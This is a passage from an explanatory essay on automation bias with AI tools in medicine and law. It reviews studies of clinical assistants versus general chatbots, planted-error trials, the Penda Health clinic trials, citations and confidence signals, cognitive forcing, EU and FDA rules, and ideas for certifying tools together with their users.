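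Raters preferred OpenEvidence's answers to GPT-5.5's on all five criteria. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15%, and called the rest about equal. OpenEvidence's largest advantage was in source quality, and raters also found its answers easier to verify. It also led on questions from HealthBench, which had not come from its own users, but by a smaller margin.

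The results call for some caution because OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the raters. About 1% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished the survey, and half of those already had an account with the company. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those without an account. However, the researchers did not work for OpenEvidence, fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings, which is more than the *Nature Medicine* team did.

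A typical comparison took raters about two minutes, so most of them can't have looked much up. In the main analysis, they couldn't see the citations and judged the sources and the ease of verification from the text alone. Results were similar for a second group who saw the citations. The ratings show which answer doctors expected to be easier to check, but nobody timed them checking it or counted the errors they found. Preferences also don't measure how often answers were wrong, because a rater can prefer one answer when both are correct or both are wrong.

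The simplest explanation for the conflicting results is that each kind of tool did best on the questions doctors had asked it. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, whereas the questions in the study by Feng and colleagues were far longer. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors divide their questions the same way, no single figure will show which kind of tool is more accurate for all their questions.

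A third comparison, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), did not rely on either company's users. It started from real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated over 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers could then count how often an AI's plan recommended something dangerous or left out something vital.

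In the July 2026 version, four clinical assistants (OpenEvidence and products from Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, with no significant differences among them. The general models made such errors in 8.9% to 24.6% of cases. UpToDate Expert AI was not included. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases.

The makers of these products had agreed to provide access, some only after the researchers had published sample cases and the scoring method. A company that expected a bad result could have declined, as in the tests of legal tools. The researchers looked for signs that any system had memorized the published cases and found none. But when they typed some of the cases into the products by hand, the answers scored lower than those from the programming interface. Doctors who type in their questions may therefore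 get somewhat worse advice than the headline figures suggest.

Unlike the other two comparisons, this one gives error rates that can be used in the break-even formula. As before, the calculation assumes that doctors check 80% of a general model's answers and find 90% of the errors in those. To leave as few severe errors as with the best general model, they would have to check between 16% and 60% of a clinical assistant's answers, depending on the assistant. To match the worst general model, they would not have to check any. This margin is much larger than the one the independent tests found for legal tools.

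The margin may be larger, because omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and opening the articles cited in an answer won't usually reveal that it should have recommended an urgent referral. If omissions account for 80% of each system's severe errors and checking finds none of them, careful users of the best general model would still leave severe errors in about 7.6% of cases. That is more than any of the four clinical assistants would leave with no checking.

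This calculation leaves out what doctors already know. A doctor may notice a missing referral without opening any source. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students noticed many dangerous orders without looking them up, but they noticed fewer when they expected the system to warn them. Wu and colleagues worry about a similar effect, because an incomplete answer from a trusted tool looks the same as a complete one.

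### Do doctors open the sources?

Links to sources are the main safeguard that clinical assistants offer. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations in the product's answers to 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references and found three with attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported what OpenEvidence had written, so the product could still cite real sources for false statements, a problem Magesh and colleagues found in legal tools.

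The citations averaged 33 per prompt. A doctor between appointments can open one or two of them but won't read all 33, so a long list of references may make an answer look better checked than it is.

No published study seems to have measured how often doctors open these links. The companies could probably count this from their own logs. That count would be the most direct evidence on checking in any profession that uses these tools, especially if it covered the same doctors in their first month and after a year.

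Nadler told Palmer that doctors also check the product by starting with questions whose answers they know, using the replies to decide how far to trust it, and then moving on to harder questions. This test takes little effort, because a doctor can recognize a wrong answer in her own field without looking it up. But it measures accuracy on familiar subjects, and she will rely on the product most for unfamiliar ones. The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were introduced to the AI in a similar way and then accepted many wrong suggestions.

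In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, in which a language model gives each answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the cited studies and the strength of their results. The grades could direct doctors' attention to answers that rest on weak research. They could also persuade doctors that they don't need to open the sources of an answer with an A, even though the assistant may have misread them. Doximity, by contrast, pays for specialists to review a subset of its AI's answers.

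Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from the specialized tool OpenEvidence than from general models, partly because it gives references. But he also said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation it made.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what doctors do with bad advice from AI. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, along with their usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

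About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three doctors scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing which participants had received the errors. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

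These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points, to roughly 62%. The physicians had been trained to spot such errors, could choose whether to use the tool and had more than 12 minutes per case, but many followed the wrong advice.

One objection is that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A colleague's mistaken opinion or a misprint in a textbook would also lower their scores. On this view, the trial shows only that bad advice is worse than good advice, not that doctors are particularly prone to defer to a machine.

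The objection is strong because both groups had AI. A third group working without it would show how much of the gap came from harm done by wrong advice and how much from losing the help of correct advice. If unaided physicians had scored 75%, correct advice would have raised scores by about ten points, and advice with errors in half the cases would have lowered them by less than two. In that case, ChatGPT would have helped on balance as long as it was wrong in fewer than about 43% of cases. If unaided physicians had scored 85%, correct advice would have added nothing, and almost the whole gap would be harm. Goddard's review of older aids found that most clinicians who agreed with a wrong computer reading would probably have been wrong without it too.

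A group given the same wrong advice by a human specialist would answer the different question of whether doctors defer more to AI than to human specialists. If that group's scores fell just as far, the problem would be deference to advice in general, and the term "automation bias" would add little. If they fell less, something about the AI, perhaps its fluent and confident style, would be making doctors less critical.

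The trial by Qazi and colleagues does not show what a specialist label does, because they used a general-purpose model and told everyone in both groups that it was ChatGPT. To test the label, researchers would have to give some physicians the same flawed text under the name of a clinical product. The trial does show that a tool can mislead doctors without a medical brand. This limits how much worse a label could make the problem, but about 30% of the participants did not consult ChatGPT and might have consulted a product with a medical name.

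Doctors also ignore good advice. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American physicians to work on some of their cases with ordinary references, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. The physicians wrote better plans when they had AI, but they often left out valuable recommendations from GPT-5.4, and many AI systems scored higher alone. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the AI's. More trust would have helped in this trial and less would have helped in the Pakistani one, but neither group had a reliable way to tell which advice was good.

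### Trials in working clinics

Tests on written cases can't measure how many errors reach patients. The largest attempt to measure this was at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. With Penda's tool, AI Consult, the clinician decides first, which reverses the usual arrangement. GPT-4o, with instructions that summarize Kenyan guidelines, checks the notes in the background. It shows a green mark if it finds no problems, a yellow one for advice the clinician may open, and a red alert the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

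*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had the AI tool with colleagues who didn't, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who didn't know about the tool read the notes from a random sample of visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had it. The published figures imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it.

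OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

AI Consult does not seem to have made clinicians careless. During the study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed between 45% and 50% among clinicians who never saw the alerts. Clinicians in the AI group apparently learned to avoid mistakes before the tool flagged them. They may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts even when the care was no better.

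The green marks carry more risk because a clinician could take them to mean "correct". Raters found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's final verdict on the treatment was green. The colors were still informative, since that was half the share for visits that ended in red.

Better access to advice was also not enough by itself. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the tool would have raised for clinicians without it. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to about 20%, half the rate in the group without the tool, and treatment errors clearly declined only after that.

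*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the same tool that followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Expert reviewers again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians with AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of these clinicians' patients and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't have the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none.

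Averages like these can hide individual successes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri who credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Most patients at such clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors may barely change the failure rate.

In the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 72% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of these lapses were probably failures to act on it rather than overreliance.

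A study in Nigeria gives reason to doubt results based on written notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infections showed no clear gain either. AI feedback can evidently make a record more convincing without improving care, which may explain part of the improvement in Penda's notes.

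The health workers had been told that the feedback might be flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The model made almost four recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as toward them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the workers did not filter out the less helpful advice. The workers were not simply trusting the model, since they rejected most of its suggestions. They lacked the knowledge to tell which suggestions were wrong, and a warning to check more would not have given them that knowledge.

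## What keeps users checking

A specialized tool that errs less often than a chatbot will leave fewer errors in the finished work if people check its output as carefully as they checked the chatbot's. A firm that could keep its staff checking at little expense would have much less reason to worry that a "specialized" or "certified" label makes them check less.

Telling people to check more may not be enough. The Nigerian health workers rejected most of the AI's suggestions but could barely tell the good ones from the bad. A measure can help by getting users to check more often or catch more errors, as long as it doesn't take too much time or make them reject too many right answers.

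### Accountability, colleagues and practice

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment on whether people watch an aid more closely when they have to answer for the results. Students used an imperfect automated aid in a flight simulation, and the researchers told some of them they would have to justify their performance. Those who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors.

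The benefit depended on what the students were held accountable for. A firm that judges its lawyers mainly on speed can't expect the same benefit, but a partner who asks an associate to show where each case supports the brief might get it. Courts already hold lawyers responsible for verifying their filings, but Howe filed his briefs without properly checking them. A rare penalty that comes months later may influence people less than a conversation they expect that afternoon.

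Adding a second person helps less than one might expect. In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that professional pilots flying in pairs were no better at avoiding automation bias than pilots flying alone. Both pilots see the same displays, and each may assume that the other is watching the displays. Similarly, a second lawyer who reads an AI-drafted brief for style adds little protection against misdescribed cases unless she also looks up the cases.

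Practice with a faulty aid is more promising. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, which counted the readings people opened to verify a diagnosis, some participants experienced failures of the aid during training, while the researchers only told the others that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the readings, though not all of them, and the training did not remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis. The study was small and can't show whether the effect would last for months.

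Taking a course on AI differs from getting practice with its failures. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points even though they had taken a 20-hour course. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, concludes that the course did not affect automation bias. The trial can't show that, because everyone in it had taken the course.

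Ashoo also describes a study in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Accountability can make people try harder, but they still need enough medical knowledge to recognize a wrong statement.

### Why general warnings do little

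A notice that an AI can make mistakes applies equally to its right and wrong answers. A lawyer can't use it to decide which of 20 citations to open, and opening all of them takes as long as it would without the notice. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures examined, although such warnings are among the easiest for a company to add.

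A warning can do harm if it makes users a little more suspicious of every answer. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a warning leads a user who would have accepted them all to reject one in ten, regardless of whether they are right. She would then reject about eight right answers along with two wrong ones.

Something like this may have happened in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study of 131 people in Germany and online. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether images were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did their task alone and then, at least a day later in the laboratory version, with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers told half of the participants to remain skeptical and review each piece of advice, gave the others neutral instructions, and then made the advice much less accurate for part of the second session.

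The skeptical instruction made performance worse and did not change how much participants said they trusted or distrusted the AI. After the advice deteriorated, both groups reported more trust in it than before, so the instruction doesn't seem to have helped people notice the decline.

These participants could check the advice only against their own judgment. The study shows the downside of asking people for doubt they have no way to resolve. A lawyer who becomes suspicious can look up the case, so the same instruction might help her.

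Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated numbers from images with advice from a language model. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. In some versions, people became more confident after making bad decisions.

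### Signals about a particular answer

A signal that varies from answer to answer can help users decide which answers to check most carefully. In June 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted a randomized trial of such signals, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

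Half of the physicians saw two additional cues. The first was a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The second was a confidence rating for the recommendation in front of them, shown with a colored light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the rating was the average confidence of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

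Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract reports this difference only for all six cases combined, not separately for right and wrong advice. If the cues had no effect when the advice was right, they raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. If they also lowered scores on the other cases by making physicians doubt good advice, the gain on the flawed cases was larger.

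The planted errors may have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in practice. The researchers inserted mistakes into recommendations that GPT-5.1 helped rate, and a model may spot an inserted mistake more easily than one of its own. Several models can also make the same real error. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people were much more likely to abandon a right answer when AIs agreed on the same wrong one, and a green light on a wrong answer would give similar false reassurance.

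The trial can't show which cue helped, but another study suggests it was the confidence signals. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performed. Showing them how the AI had done on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy did not. The participants didn't report understanding the system any better, which Wang takes as a sign that people learn when to rely on an AI more through exposure than through explanation.

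Sellers usually advertise one overall figure, which can hide large differences between tasks. In work by Cabrera and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. Sellers could publish such descriptions, but they have a commercial reason not to publicize their products' weaknesses.

Users may also read a reassuring signal as proof that the answer has already been checked. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings. One said he would use them to guide his checking, but another thought that a high rating meant the AI had verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

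Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various confidence ratings and source labels. The ratings and labels had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answers were, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether an answer was right. As with the certificate in *Certified But Imperfect*, the effect disappears only for users who find out about the errors.

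A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In the pilot study *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had a chatbot begin some of its answers with "I'm not sure". People opened the cited source for 70% of those answers and 30% of the others. This measures checking directly, but only six people took part. The published percentages also imply, oddly, that people who did not open the source accepted about 62% of answers with a relevant source and nearly all of those with an irrelevant one, although they had no way of knowing which was which. A larger study might find a much smaller effect.

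### When a citation replaces a check

A citation makes checking easier because the user doesn't have to search for the evidence. Ashoo divides the verification of a medical answer into three steps. A doctor has to confirm that the sources exist and contain what the AI claims, that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from all of them and suits the patient. A link speeds up the first step but does little for the other two. If the first step turns up no problems, the doctor may feel she has verified the whole answer.

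How the tool presents its evidence can change how many errors people catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

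The last two columns of the table are calculated from the groups' overall accuracy and the share of answers they accepted.

| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | About 74% | About 91% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | About 81% | About 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | About 41% | About 98% |

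Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but they made very different errors. Out of 100 answers, people with the AI explanation would accept about 18 wrong ones, compared with eight for people with the full article and six for people with the paragraphs. The AI explanation group made up for most of this by rejecting almost no right answers. That is a bad tradeoff for a lawyer, who can be punished for a single false citation.

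The explanations probably did more harm than a well-designed checking feature would. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. A feature such as CoCounsel's, which assesses whether an authority supports a claim, would not necessarily have this bias.

Retrieved paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, though the difference between full text and retrieved paragraphs could be due to chance. Legal and medical questions often require combining several passages, because an exception that changes the answer may be pages away from the passage a tool selects.

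Professionals may also resist a persuasive explanation better than the public does. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI to help diagnose skin conditions. The AI's explanations improved laypeople's diagnoses when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

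The best evidence on citations comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built CORA, a specialized tool that answers dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw CORA's answers with the cited passages. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

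The passages were a useful guide on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. But apparent support also made wrong answers more convincing:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
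| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had answered correctly abandoned their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues conclude that a citation can replace the checking it was meant to encourage.

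That conclusion needs qualifying, because these physicians did check. The study made them rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They failed to spot the problem, so requiring lawyers to open every link might not prevent the same mistake. The figures for wrong advice also rest on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supporting passages at random, so the questions with a misleading passage may have been harder.

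Many users never open a source. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

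This is better evidence that trust affects checking than a survey would be, because the researchers recorded what people did. It also suggests how a label could affect checking, since a seal or a familiar publisher's name influences users before they see any answers. But Yazan and colleagues did not vary a label, and a person's general trust in chatbots may be harder to change than their opinion of one product.

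### Making users think first

A tool can interrupt users' habit of accepting its answers, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. It might withhold its advice until the user has committed to a decision, or ask the user to explain why the advice could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that had positive effects in experiments.

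The main drawback of cognitive forcing functions is that people dislike them. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A company that sells its product as a way to save time has little reason to add one, and a busy lawyer might switch to a product without one.

Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

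*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checking may take up scarce time, strengthen an accountant's attachment to a mistaken first view or become an empty routine. If a program makes a lawyer tick a box beside every citation, she can still tick them all without reading the cases.

Doctors still seem to benefit from AI when they are asked to decide first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Penda's AI Consult gives the second opinion. Deciding first suits diagnosis better than legal research, because a lawyer who asks for precedents often has no answer of her own yet.

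### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. Companies that supply high-risk AI must design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. But people can be aware of the bias and still not check, and a supplier that met this duty with a general warning would be using one of the weakest measures for getting them to check.

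The Act goes further for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The separate checks are an important difference from Mosier's study, where the paired pilots had no such independent task.

Article 14 currently has little effect on the products discussed here. It does not yet cover AI medical devices. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but to AI in regulated products such as medical devices only from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps courts research and interpret the law, but not research tools that lawyers use for their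 clients.

The US FDA's guidance on decision-support software explains what a program must offer to qualify for the exemption based on independent review. The program or its labeling should describe, in language a clinician can understand, its purpose, the data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how the developers validated it. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician would not have time to review its recommendations.

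The 2022 version of the guidance also warned that people are more likely to over-rely on a single recommendation than on a list of options. In a January 2026 revision, the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against some programs that give only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, including that the clinician can review the basis for the recommendation. The change makes independent review a more important safeguard, but the physicians in Chanda's study were shown the basis for each answer and still accepted most of the wrong answers that seemed to have support.

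### Certifying the tool and its users together

Researchers have tested hardly any of these measures with specialized products that professionals can buy. CORA is specialized, but Chanda and colleagues built it for research and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook from the physicians. Qazi and colleagues used ChatGPT, and Irons and colleagues used a general open model. At Penda's clinics, coaching and rankings got clinicians to respond to more alerts from a specialized tool, but they were meant to help clinicians follow good advice rather than catch bad advice.

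A certifier could fill this gap by testing the tool and its users together, as regulators do with airliners and pilots. It would give a sample of lawyers or doctors realistic work, plant errors in some of the tool's answers and count how many remained in the finished work. A comparison group would do the same work with a general-purpose model or without AI. Chanda and colleagues propose part of this for clinical tools. They want studies to report results separately for cases where the clinician and the system disagree, and especially for cases where the system is wrong.

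Such a seal would certify a net error rate instead of a company's procedures, but it would be expensive. If users caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Sellers update their products every few months, and each update could change both the errors and how easy they are to spot. Participants would also know they were in a test. The seal might even reduce the checking it had measured, because a good result could persuade later users that they could relax.

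Repeated tests during ordinary work would avoid some of these problems. Airport security already does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling screeners whether they noticed. A law firm could occasionally insert a misdescribed case into an AI draft, see whether the lawyer catches it, and remove it before the brief leaves the office. This would combine the motivation and the training that worked best in the older experiments, which were accountability and practice on real failures. The firm could also learn whether its lawyers check a specialized tool less than a chatbot.
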